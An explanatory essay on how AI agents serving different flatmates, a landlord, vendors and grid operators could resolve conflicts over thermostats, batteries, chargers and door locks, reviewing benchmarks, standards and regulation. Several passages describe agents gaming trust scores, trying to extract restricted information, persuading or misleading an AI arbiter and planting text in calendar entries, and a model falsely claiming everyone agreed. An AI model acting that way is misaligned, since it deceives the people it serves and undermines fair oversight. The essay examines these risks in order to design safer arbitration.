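| A after | 18/20 | 12/20 | 0.578 |
| B after | 7/20 | 12/20 | 0.347 |

With one extra acceptance at the start, A wins all ten conflicts, and the gap between the scores more than quadruples. This happens whether or not A's commands were any good. An agent could also raise its score by sending commands that nobody disputes, such as switching off lights in empty rooms, and then use that score in a conflict over the temperature.

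Jlassi and colleagues avoid this loop in their own program, which settles contradictions in a memory shared by several agents. The program updates an agent's trust score only when someone outside the system has established who was right. Otherwise the score drifts back towards a neutral 0.5, falling from 0.9 to 0.7 after 30 days without new evidence. Trust earned on one subject doesn't carry over to another. This method works for facts, such as whether a window was open, but it is harder to apply to the temperatures Tom and Ruth want, because neither of them is wrong.

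Rangila and colleagues tested S5-SHB only in simulation, with models from Google's Gemini family. The system accepted 99 to 100 percent of the agents' decisions in eight sessions with 16 simulated devices, and all 3,916 decisions in ten more sessions. They also report that the arbitration resolved every conflict and always preserved safety decisions. But a high acceptance rate shows only that commands got through. The evaluation doesn't compare the model's choices with what residents would have wanted. If the score uses the same acceptance rate, it would barely distinguish one agent from another. All the agents also worked for one household, so none had a reason to mislead the arbiter.

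### One assistant, several bosses

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle people who disagree. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, puts one assistant in an office with several simulated employees, each with an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for the most senior executives. The team tested 26 models on three tasks.

| Task | What the assistant has to do | Measures |
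|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Choose which requests to accept, and carry out requests that may conflict | Selection score and execution accuracy |
| Controlling access | Give restricted information only to authorised people, some of whose colleagues try to trick it | Privacy (unauthorised people who learn nothing) and utility (authorised people who get what they need) |
| Arranging a meeting | Find a time that suits everyone required to attend | Success rate |

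The selection score is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept three requests and accepts those three and one other, it scores 6/7, or 86 percent. Execution accuracy is the share of checkable requirements, such as a 100-word limit, that the response meets.

These are the results for six of the newest models in the test, in percent.

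| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
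| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 78.7 |

GPT-5.6-Sol kept almost every secret but failed to serve authorised people about 40 percent of the time. An arbiter that behaved the same way would keep the landlord from learning when Ruth sleeps, but might also refuse to tell Ruth who had changed the thermostat.

Execution accuracy fell when users' requests conflicted, from 94.2 to 91.2 percent for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Yang and colleagues also gave four older models the highest-ranking user's requests alone. That helped the two weaker models but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so part of the drop may have come from harder requests rather than the conflict.

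Privacy weakened over time, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 percent in the first round to 91.1 percent in the tenth. A landlord's agent that was refused information about the tenants could keep asking with almost no effort. The effect of other users being present varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points when several users were present and by 7 when it faced the attacker alone. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 percent of conversations alone with an attacker, but in none with several users present.

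### Policy text and an external gate

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies for conflicting instructions. One added a policy text to the prompt, with a verified list of users and their authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The other used an external gate to remove every request from lower-ranking users before the model received the rest. The gate had to be given in advance whose requests should prevail, so it was a diagnostic test and not a usable product. This table shows the change in execution accuracy, in percentage points.

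| Model | Policy text | External gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.0 | +15.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | +7.3 | −5.2 |

Only the changes of −5.8, +7.3 and +15.3 are clearly distinguishable from chance. Writing the household's rules into a prompt might therefore help one model and harm another. The gate can also remove information the model needs. If the gate deleted Ruth's request because Tom ranked higher, the model would have no reason to suggest the heater at Tom's desk.

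A model's assumptions about who matters can also affect its decisions. In a variant of the test, the most junior job title usually had the highest authority level, and the models were told that authority didn't follow titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, while the other three models were unaffected. The word "landlord" might similarly bias a model that is supposed to treat the landlord and the tenants alike.

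Meetings were the hardest task, largely because the assistant had to keep track of separate people. When a single organiser spoke for everyone and the calendars and constraints stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four older models. Llama-3-70B once announced that everyone had agreed on a time after one participant had clearly ruled it out.

Tests with one agent and several users, including Muses-Bench, apply only partly to the flat. The offices in Muses-Bench also have a known hierarchy, which Tom and Ruth lack. BACnet's priority array can follow such a hierarchy without a language model. Yang and colleagues stress that the ranking they use is a benchmark setting and that real users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

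### Agreement without an arbiter

If models reliably reached the same judgment, a household might not need a central arbiter. Each agent could work out who should win, and the loser would defer. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) tested this with simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. When several robots chose the same goal or square, each asked its own copy of a language model who should have it. If the answers differed, the robots waited and tried once more. If they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

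In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from an alternative. Robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from the alternative. The team finishes in 8 steps if robot 1 gets the contested goal, but in only 5 if robot 2 does. Both copies of the model chose robot 2. A fixed rule that favours the lowest-numbered robot would have chosen robot 1.

The seven models received 8,511 conflicts, and five of them agreed in more than 90 percent of cases at the first attempt. Gemma 4 12B reached 99 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 61 percent. Compared with the lowest-number rule, the models reduced the average finishing time by 0.3 to 2.8 steps, and failed trials fell from 37 to 9.

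The lowest-number rule is a weak baseline because it ignores distance. The best model needed 13.7 steps on average, while an ordinary program comparing every possible assignment needed 13.2. When the steps each assignment takes are known and shared by everyone, calculation is still the better arbiter.

The robots also had advantages that agents in the flat would lack. They were identical copies with the same information and the same payoff, so no robot could gain by insisting on its own answer, and Sinishaw and colleagues measured whether they could find a common one. Tom's and Ruth's agents may run on different models, and each has a reason to nominate its own principal.

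### How advocates sway a judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis (2026), comes closer to that situation because two sides argue for opposite outcomes. The researchers chose 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and models in 20 configurations then decided the cases. The advocates swapped sides at random, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate should have won half the time.

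Stronger advocates won 58 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the strongest won 63 to over 90 percent of the time. Part of this advantage may be legitimate, since a judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. Those advocates did better in all eight comparisons, which suggests that content matters, but the gains were small. Tom could gain from having a better agent than Ruth even with a fair-minded judge, just as he could in direct negotiation.

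A model that resists persuasion isn't always a good judge. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, was the least persuadable judge when both sides argued, but reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58 percent of trials, so it was probably choosing almost at random. Reversing the order changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's decision in 11 percent of trials. Some or all of those changes may be ordinary variation, because the model didn't always give the same answer even without any arguments.

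Some models reverse their decisions much more often when the losing side argues back in the same conversation. Suttle and Lillis had each model judge a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in 11 to 18 percent of cases when the argument arrived in a new conversation, and in 55 to 66 percent when it arrived as a reply to the earlier decision. GPT-5.1 reversed its decision in only 6 to 11 percent of cases when the argument arrived as a reply. An arbiter should therefore receive both sides' arguments together, and an appeal should start a new conversation that includes the other side.

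A plausible argument can also sway a judge that has seen evidence against it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question and an answer. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29 to 30 percent of those that came with a plausible one. A plain justification worked about as well as a deliberately persuasive one, whereas generic text that didn't support the answer had no such effect. In the flat, an agent might sway the arbiter without intending to manipulate it, because a sensible-sounding account of why the room feels cold could outweigh a sensor that reads 22 degrees.

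The explanations also made the judges more willing to accept right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. A household that checked only how often its arbiter was right could miss the problem. Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers included explanations. Cai and colleagues also tried warning the judges and having them solve the question first, but these measures gave limited help, and only to some models.

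Planted text can also reach an arbiter indirectly, for example through a calendar entry or a device's name. None of these experiments measured how often such text would change a decision about a device. An arbiter that reads everything in the home is more exposed to it than one that receives a few fixed fields, which is a good reason to limit the input.

### Models that propose and code that decides

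The best evidence for using a language model as a go-between comes from an experiment in which the model could not impose a decision. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

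They did so 87 percent of the time. People who had received a proposal were also 0.74 points more satisfied with the final deal on a seven-point scale, and considered it fairer. The proposals rarely changed the price, much as the heater at Tom's desk doesn't change the thermostat setting. They added other terms that the participants' own agreements almost never contained.

This success may depend on the price having been fixed first, so that the buyer could reveal an urgent deadline without having to pay more. Flatmates negotiate again the next day, so what Ruth reveals on Monday could weaken her position on Tuesday. The participants were also people who could judge the offer for themselves. When both sides are represented by agents, as with the mediator that Poudel and colleagues tested on a power grid, someone has to trust each agent to judge correctly what its principal would accept.

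A system can also use the model only to describe the facts and have code make the decision. In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) have three models read the same report and fill in the same form. If the models disagree about a field, the system marks it as conflicting. A program then tries every possible value for the unresolved fields and acts only if they all lead to the same action.

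Suppose the flat's policy is to heat to 18 degrees when Tom is out, 19 when he is at home and Ruth is asleep, and 21 when both are up. The models disagree about whether Ruth is asleep. If Tom is out, the program sets 18 either way. If Tom is at home, the result could be 19 or 21, so the program leaves the decision to the residents or to a default.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on reports of software flaws. In 12 of 36 cases, the right response was not to act. The cautious method made no mistakes in those 12 and acted in 17 of the other 24. A majority vote acted in 20 of the 24 but made one mistake. Letting the last model's answer stand caused two to four mistakes, depending only on the order in which the answers arrived.

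In a separate test, a language model applying the written policy itself chose the right action in only 24 percent of cases, while code applying the same policy was right every time. The code's perfect score is unsurprising, because the correct answers came from the policy. But given the model's low score, a household that has already agreed on a rule has little reason to ask a model to apply it instead of code.

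Fixed code still depends on truthful input, and the guarantee from Shan and colleagues does not cover invented facts. Jlassi and colleagues reduce this risk by grading the evidence for each claim. A sensor reading counts for 0.85 and an agent's unsupported claim for 0.30, however confident the agent says it is. The program averages this grade with scores for recency and trust. A new claim scores 1 for recency, and neutral trust scores 0.50. If Ruth's agent claims without evidence that she is asleep, its claim scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60. If Tom's agent supplies a sensor reading that she is up, its claim scores 0.78 and prevails. When two scores are less than 0.05 apart, the program keeps both claims and leaves the existing one in force.

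On a synthetic test, this reduced the share of decisions that wrongly replaced or kept a value to 13 percent, from 23 percent under a rule that favours the latest claim. The program also decided only 58 percent of cases instead of 97, leaving the rest open. Of the cases it did decide, it still got 31 percent wrong. Anyone can replay its reasoning and find the error, but that doesn't guarantee good decisions.

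### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would collect several hundred real disputes from people who share homes. Each resident would privately state which outcomes they could accept, and an agent instructed to serve only that resident would then argue for them. The same disputes would go to a model that decides, a model that proposes while code enforces the limits, and a fixed rule such as the median. The residents would rate the outcomes without knowing which arbiter produced them.

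The researchers would then repeat each dispute with changes that shouldn't affect the ruling. They would reverse the order of the agents, reword a request, send it five times, or give one side a more persuasive model. Because a model can rule differently on identical input, they would also rerun each dispute unchanged and compare how often the ruling changes with and without the alterations. They would also have one agent exaggerate its principal's discomfort or plant a misleading note in a calendar, to measure how much an agent can gain by cheating.

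The test would need to be large, because serious mistakes may be rare. An arbiter that broke no safety limit in 300 independent disputes could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent. A trial in occupied homes would have to follow, because people may accept a temperature on a questionnaire and then find that it keeps them awake at night.

If residents clearly preferred the deciding model's outcomes, and rewording its input changed its decisions no more often than rerunning the same input did, the household would have good reason to let it settle disputes over comfort. If the proposing model satisfied residents equally well and broke fewer limits, the household would gain nothing by giving a model the final say.

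## Who has the last word on heating, batteries and chargers?

Even if a household lets a language model settle every dispute over comfort, it may be unable to overrule the battery vendor or the grid operator. Both may have contracts that let them control the equipment, and the law may also give the grid operator that right. Standards bodies and regulators have written rules for some of these conflicts, but the rules differ on whether a resident can refuse.

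### What each side can claim

The residents live with the result. Ruth can't sleep in a hot bedroom, and a cold one can be dangerous for someone who is old or ill. A grid operator can't tell who is in the room. People who buy a car charger also expect to decide when it runs.

The vendor may be an aggregator, a firm that pools many customers' equipment and sells the combined effect. One home battery hardly matters to a power market, but a thousand of them supplying 5 kilowatts each provide 5 megawatts. The aggregator can sell that power only if it can rely on the batteries. If Amir accepts a discount for sharing his battery and his agent withdraws the battery whenever prices peak, the vendor loses the sale after giving him the discount.

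The grid operator has to protect equipment that everyone shares. If a whole street charges its cars at six, the local transformer can overload and cut off neighbours who don't own a car. Letting the operator limit power can also help people connect new devices. According to Germany's network regulator, because network operators there may now reduce the power of heat pumps and chargers, they can no longer refuse or delay connecting new ones on the grounds that the local network might overload (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023).

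The vendor has the weakest claim in an emergency, because money can compensate it for a lost sale. But the battery can't treat commands that protect a transformer differently from commands that protect profits unless someone labels them.

### How IEEE 2030.5 ranks programmes

IEEE 2030.5 is a communication standard for controlling solar inverters, batteries and other grid-connected equipment. IEEE (2024) published the current edition, IEEE 2030.5-2023, in December 2024. It is compatible with the 2018 edition, except that it no longer requires certain control modes. The 2018 rules for conflicting commands, in IEEE's *Common application functionality*, work as follows.

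1. Each programme that controls equipment has a "primacy" number. The lowest number has the highest rank, so 0 supersedes 1 and 1 supersedes 2.
2. A programme sends events, each with a command, a start time and a duration.
3. If two events overlap and set the same control, the device follows the one with the lower primacy number.
4. If the numbers are equal, the more recently created event wins.

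When no event is active, the device returns to a default setting. According to the Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group's *CSIP Implementation Guide* (2018), which explains how utilities should apply the standard, local commands are expected to outrank system-wide ones, so a command for one feeder (the line that supplies a neighbourhood) would usually take precedence over one for the utility's whole territory. An update to the guide is due, according to the SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5 CSIP Sub-Profiles Library* (2026).

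Unlike BACnet's priority array, the standard doesn't restore a command after another replaces it. Suppose a utility orders a battery to discharge at 2 kilowatts from five to nine, then creates a second event for 4 kilowatts from six to seven. At seven the battery goes to its default setting, not back to 2 kilowatts. To get 2 kilowatts from seven to nine, the utility has to send another event.

Commands for different controls don't conflict under these rules. If one programme sets a target of 5 kilowatts and another sets a maximum of 3, both are in force, and the battery can stay within the limit by supplying 3 kilowatts.

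The SunSpec Alliance's *IEEE 2030.5* argues that this predictability lets a device take part in several programmes at once, whereas most devices are now tied to one. But the ranking depends on service providers being honest, because they choose their own primacy values. The standard acknowledges that it can't stop a disreputable provider from misrepresenting its communications. An aggregator could, for example, give a trading programme a primacy of 0, the highest priority.

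The standard treats the household separately. It defines an override as "a local act by the end user", such as pressing a button, and requires the device to respond without the random delay it may apply to other changes. Utilities use those delays to keep thousands of devices from switching at the same moment. A command that Tom's agent sends from a company's server may not count as a local act by Tom. If it does, thousands of agents reacting to the same event could switch devices within seconds, with no delay to spread out the surge. People pressing buttons would be much less likely to act at the same time.

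### Matter's two opt-outs

Matter, the smart home standard, separates commands by purpose instead of ranking them. An energy management system can ask an appliance to change its power, start later or pause. The system labels each request as either local optimisation, such as using the home's own solar power, or grid optimisation. The appliance also has an opt-out state, which the user may be able to set on the device. According to the rules reproduced in Matter.js, that state determines which requests the appliance must reject.

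| Opt-out state | Request for local reasons | Request for grid reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Local opt-out | Rejected | Allowed |
| Grid opt-out | Allowed | Rejected |
| Full opt-out | Rejected | Rejected |

Tom could therefore let his own agent schedule the car charger while refusing requests made on the grid's behalf. This is the clearest right of refusal in the four rule sets, but it depends on how each request is labelled. If the vendor's service described a sale to the grid as local optimisation, the grid opt-out would give the charger no basis for rejecting it. The opt-out also does not settle a dispute between Tom's agent and Amir's, because both would presumably give local reasons.

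This wording dates from Matter 1.3. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Energy Management* (2026) describes later additions, including support for batteries and heat pumps in version 1.4 and for electricity prices and grid conditions in 1.5. Matter still needs another protocol to carry the grid operator's signal to the home's energy management system. Matter.js names IEEE 2030.5 and OpenADR, a standard for demand response. Green Energy Options' *OpenADR 3 to Matter interworking reference specification* (2025) covers how to connect OpenADR to Matter. The translation also has to preserve the signal's purpose, or the opt-out won't work.

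### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act gives the resident no opt-out, but it limits what the network operator can do. The detailed rules are in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen und steuerbaren Netzanschlüssen* (2023). They cover private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and the charging of batteries, if the equipment has a connection of more than 4.2 kilowatts and went into service after 2023. Most older equipment is exempt or subject to transitional rules.

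The operator must intervene when current or voltage endangers the local network. It must base the decision on recent measurements, such as minute-by-minute readings from at least 15 percent of the area's connections. It may reduce power only as far and for as long as necessary, without discriminating between households. It must then restore power gradually so that the network doesn't overload again.

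The household chooses how it wants to receive the limit. Under direct control, each device gets its own limit, which can't be lower than 4.2 kilowatts. (For heat pumps and air conditioning above 11 kilowatts, the minimum is 40 percent of the connection's capacity.) Alternatively, an energy management system receives one limit for all the devices and divides the power as the household wishes. Without any of those larger units, the minimum for n devices is

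4.2 + (n − 1) × g × 4.2 kilowatts,

where g allows for the fact that devices rarely all run at full power together. It is 0.8 for two devices and 0.75 for three, so three devices are guaranteed

4.2 + 2 × 0.75 × 4.2 = 10.5 kilowatts.

In exchange, the household pays less for using the network. It can choose a fixed discount of €110 to €190 a year, depending on the area, or, with a separate meter, 60 percent off the network charge for each unit of electricity. Households with the fixed discount can also choose a network charge that varies by time of day. These options are still in use. In October 2026, *Wärmepumpenstrom unter 22 Cent* (2026) cited section 14a as one reason why some heat-pump tariffs cost less than 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. The regulator is drafting a general reform of network charges, so the discounts may change.

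The rules explicitly give the network operator's limit precedence over any incompatible command from the vendor's market-based control, and the household must make sure its equipment complies. Within the flat, the discount lowers Amir's bill, but Tom may be the one who gets less heat.

Consentec (2022), in an analysis for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, criticised an early draft of the rules for setting no limit on daily hours of control. The final rules limit only "preventive" cuts, to two hours a day. Operators may use these cuts temporarily where they don't yet have live measurements. Cuts based on measurements can last as long as the danger does. Operators must publish their interventions and consider upgrading the network if they expect more, which makes it harder for them to keep controlling household equipment permanently instead of laying a new cable.

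### Britain's rules for competing operators

Two grid operators can also want the same battery to do opposite things. On a windy night, Britain's national operator might pay an aggregator to charge batteries and absorb surplus power, while the local network company pays households to use less because a transformer is near its limit. Each request would undo the other, and customers would pay for both.

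Britain's primacy rules address such clashes between particular services. Rule 1a, for example, covers conflicts between flexibility bought by a local network and the Balancing Mechanism, the national market for adjusting supply and demand at short notice. SP Energy Networks (2023) ran a trial of this rule with the national operator. The industry published further rules in October 2024 and version 2.0 of the Energy Networks Association's *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025) in January 2025.

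At the end of 2025, Elexon took over from the association's programme as "market facilitator", to align local and national markets (Elexon, 2026). In December 2025, the energy regulator, Ofgem, decided on new licence conditions that require the local networks and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) to comply with Elexon's Flexibility Market Rules (*Licence modifications to support the Market Facilitator*, 2025), although NESO (2025) notes "certain caveats" to its own obligation.

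The arrangements are unfinished. In the Energy Networks Association's *Reformed National Pricing Call for Input (NESO) ENA Response* (2026), the network companies gave NESO's principles for reforming the national system a confidence score of 3 out of 5. They objected that the principles didn't mention local networks' needs, and wanted primacy rules developed and applied before they would be more confident. Even if the primacy rules were complete, the aggregator could only use them to decide which operator to obey, not to judge whether Ruth's bedroom was too hot.

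### One evening, three demands

Suppose the flat is in Germany and has a heat pump that needs 4 kilowatts, an 11-kilowatt car charger and a battery that can supply 5 kilowatts for two hours. All three are new and large enough to fall under section 14a. The car needs 22 kilowatt-hours by seven in the morning. At six in the evening, the network operator reduces the devices to their guaranteed minimum for two hours. At the same time, the vendor wants to sell the battery's power, and Tom's agent is trying to get the flat warm and the car charged as soon as possible.

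| Arrangement | Car charges at | Battery power left to sell | Car is full at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control of each device | 4.2 kW | 5 kW | 21:14 |
| Shared limit, vendor sells the battery's power | 6.5 kW | 5 kW | 20:49 |
| Shared limit, flat uses the battery's power | 11 kW | None | 20:00 |

(The times assume that full power returns at eight. A gradual return would make the first two somewhat later.)

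The heat pump keeps running at 4 kilowatts in every case, so a shared limit of 10.5 kilowatts leaves 6.5 for the car. If the battery supplies the flat, the heat pump and charger can use 15 kilowatts between them while drawing only 10 from the network. This is allowed because the limit applies to power drawn from the network, but the vendor then has nothing to sell.

Both of the others can get what they need within the network operator's limit. The dispute is over the battery. Since the car doesn't have to be fully charged until morning, Tom's agent should defer unless he needs the car that evening. The vendor could pay the household a little for the 49-minute delay.

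Applied to the same evening, the four rule sets settle different parts of the dispute.

| Rule set | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2030.5 | Which programme's event a device follows | Whether the ranks are deserved, and whether an agent can use the resident's override |
| Matter | Whether the charger must reject a request made for the grid | Whether the label is true, and which resident sets the opt-out |
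| Section 14a | That the network limit beats the vendor's plan, and how much power remains | Who gets the battery's power, and how the residents share what is left |
| Britain's primacy rules | Which operator's service comes first when two clash | Everything between the household and the vendor |

Matter's rules can conflict with section 14a. Tom could put the charger in grid opt-out under Matter, but section 14a requires the charger to remain controllable at all times. If the network operator's limit reached the charger as a Matter request, the charger would have to reject it under Matter and obey it under section 14a. The installer would need to route the limit so that the opt-out doesn't block it.

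*Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung* is a plan for controlling local electricity networks from the German engineering association VDE. It leaves out control at an apartment building's connection point, partly because the connection's owner might have to be involved as well as its users. In the flat, that would bring the landlord back into the dispute.

### Locked thermostats in Colorado

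Xcel Energy confirmed that on 30 August 2022 it locked 22,000 customers in Colorado out of their own thermostats for hours, as Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports. Hot weather and the loss of a power plant had left the utility short of electricity.

All of them had signed up for AC Rewards, which paid $100 on enrolment and $25 a year. In return, they let the utility control the temperature during an emergency, according to KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022). The lock affected nearly half of the roughly 45,600 customers enrolled. This was the first such emergency in Colorado since the programme began.

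One customer told Denver7 that he could normally override such a message, but this time his thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Some people reported indoor temperatures up to 88 °F (31 °C). Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary.

That is a fair answer to the claim that the utility had no right to act, but a weaker one to the complaint about heat. People who had always been able to override an event could reasonably have expected to do so again, whatever the terms said, and a setpoint doesn't guarantee a temperature. A German household under section 14a at least knows it will keep 4.2 kilowatts of power, although that doesn't guarantee a temperature either.

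We can't tell from the reports how many of the 22,000 wanted to override the lock. Dozens complained on social media, but others may have been out, comfortable or unaware of it. Three years later, on another day of high demand, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78 °F or higher and postpone using large appliances. Such a request leaves the decision to customers, but the utility can't know in advance how much power it will save.

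### How to read an override rate

The share of customers who override an event would be the most useful figure for deciding whether a utility needs a lock, but a single average could mislead. An event on a mild day causes little discomfort, and a well-insulated home may stay comfortable for the first hour of an event on a hot day. A low override rate in short events on mild days therefore wouldn't predict what customers do in the fourth hour of an event during a heatwave, when the utility most needs the reduction.

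Payment also affects whether people override. A yearly sum like Xcel's $25 rewards people for enrolling, but it gives them no extra reason to put up with the heat on a particular afternoon unless they lose money by overriding. A payment for each completed event would give them that reason, but it could persuade someone short of money to stay in a dangerously hot room. To separate the effects of duration and payment, a utility would have to vary both at random among similar homes and compare the results at the same outdoor temperature.

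Personal agents could also make past override rates obsolete. Before overriding an event, a person has to notice the heat, find the cause and decide that it is worth getting up, whereas Tom's agent could override every event in its first second. Another agent could warm the flat beforehand so that no override is needed. Which of these happens will depend largely on the agents' instructions, so data on manual overrides can't predict it.

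Recent trials have tested parts of this arrangement. ee-news.ch's *Transnet BW, Tennet und Viessmann* (2026) reports that in the Viflex pilot, the manufacturer Viessmann connected more than 100 heat pumps in private homes to the systems of two German transmission operators. The partners concluded that household heat pumps could help prevent grid bottlenecks. The pilot tested the link between manufacturer and operators under real conditions, but it did not test a resident's AI agent that might object. In the Pacific Northwest experiment, two AI agents bargained over batteries, but this was a simulation and neither agent represented a household. A trial for the flat would need both real homes and agents that are free to refuse.

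### When a household should lose its override

The risk that overrides pose to the supply depends on how many other homes can take over. Suppose a utility needs to cut demand across a city by 1,000 kilowatts and each home can contribute 1 kilowatt. If a quarter of customers override the cut, the utility needs 1,334 homes instead of 1,000. Recruiting another 334 may well be cheaper and safer than locking everyone's thermostat.

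When the limit is a single transformer, only the homes it serves can make up for those that override. Suppose 40 homes each have a heat pump drawing 6 kilowatts, for a total of 240, and the transformer can spare only 200. If every home takes part, each gives up 1 kilowatt. If each home is guaranteed at least 4.2 kilowatts, none can give up more than 1.8, so at least 23 have to take part (23 × 1.8 = 41.4). Up to 17 can override safely, but an eighteenth would overload the transformer, because the remaining 22 would already have given up all they can.

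That suggests that before the override is removed, the network operator should have to show from measurements that overrides on the worst evenings exceed what the remaining homes can absorb, and that payments, batteries or other measures can't make up the difference in time. It should also show, from temperatures recorded inside the homes, that people stay safe during the longest cut it plans to make. An average across homes wouldn't be enough, because the person most at risk may live in the worst-insulated flat.

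Even then, the lock should apply only to the affected equipment and only while the danger lasts, and anyone with a medical need should be able to opt out. A citywide shortage could meet the same test if the realistic alternative were a blackout, which would cut off everyone's air conditioning. Xcel may have faced that risk in 2022, but a declared emergency alone doesn't prove it.

A vendor's trading plan couldn't pass this test. If Amir's agent takes back the battery during a price peak, nobody loses power, and the contract can require him to cover the vendor's loss.

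## Who has the last word on a door lock?

A contract can require Amir to pay the vendor for a lost sale of power, but money can't undo what happens when an agent opens the front door to the wrong person. A lock is also harder to share than a thermostat because it has only two states and a brief mistake can be enough to let someone in. Residents can notice and correct a temperature that is off by a degree, but they may not find out that the door was open at night until after a theft.

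A door that stays locked can be just as dangerous as one left unlocked, for example in a fire. The right default therefore depends on whether someone is entering or leaving. Residents may have good reasons to refuse someone entry, but hardly ever to stop someone from leaving, so fire-safety rules commonly require that people can open an exit door from the inside without a key. An electronic lock can comply if the inside handle moves the bolt mechanically, whatever commands the lock has received. People can then leave without waiting for a conflict between agents to be resolved.

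Some locks can't be opened by hand when the mechanism fails. A writer for Android Authority describes staying in a rental where the lock's motor lost its grip on the deadbolt. The PIN stopped working, and turning the catch on the inside didn't open the door either.

### Who has a claim to the door

Ruth sleeps behind the door, so she bears much of the risk if an agent admits the wrong person. Tom's claim is as strong as hers, because he lives there too and shouldn't need her permission to come home at two in the morning. The two claims are compatible as long as Tom can let himself in and the door locks behind him, but they conflict when his agent opens the door for somebody else.

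The landlord has to keep the building safe, and a leak in the flat can ruin the ceiling of neighbours who have no agent in the dispute. Guests have only the access that a resident gives them, but they may depend on it, as a carer does who has to get in to give a resident medication.

The vendor often has access too. *Smart Locks*, a security analysis of five commercial models, describes locks that accept commands from both a person's phone and the manufacturer's servers. The best argument for the vendor's access is that the company can repair a security flaw before burglars exploit it, but repairs don't require the power to open a customer's door. Firefighters have the strongest claim to enter, because the people inside may be unable to answer. But they can also break a door down, and a master command for every lock would be a very attractive target for criminals.

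### What people expect an automatic lock to do

*Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) applies a priority scheme to the front door of a house, where four features control the lock.

| Rank | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electronic operation | Locks or unlocks for one minute when someone uses a panel beside the door |
| 2 | Intruder defence | Keeps the door locked while sensors detect a possible intruder behind the house |
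| 3 | Hands-free entry | Unlocks for three minutes when a resident's car arrives |
| 4 | Night lock | Keeps the door locked at night |

The highest-ranked feature that currently has a setting for the lock controls it. If no feature has a setting, the lock stays as it is. A person at the panel outranks intruder defence because the sensors are likely to give false alarms and a resident being chased by an intruder has to be able to get inside.

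BACnet's priority array keeps a losing command until it can take effect, which would be dangerous for a door lock. Suppose a resident drives home, and the car sends a request to unlock the front door just as a squirrel sets off the intruder sensors. The door stays locked, so the resident walks round to the back, sees the squirrel and goes in there. If the system had kept the car's request, the front door would now open with nobody there. Zave and colleagues therefore think a feature that acts on a person's request should cancel it if it can't take effect at once.

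To test whether people could understand these rules, the researchers gave 20 employees of a large US company a 350-word manual and 20 scenarios. For each scenario, participants predicted whether the door would be locked, explained why and said what they would want the lock to do. Their predictions were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experience with technology made almost no difference to their accuracy. The lock did what most of them wanted, except when it reacted to intruder alarms during a party.

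Almost everyone can misunderstand one rule even when the average score is high. In *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, Yarosh describes *Locked or Not?*, a study she and Zave published in 2017. Participants had to predict the state of a lock from three rules and four features, and nobody got every question right. In the question that 87 percent got wrong, someone has driven home with a lot of shopping and is still carrying it in five minutes later. Under the 2015 rules, the door is unlocked during the day, since hands-free entry has expired but no other feature has sent a command to lock. Yarosh suspects that people expect an automatic lock to err on the side of staying locked.

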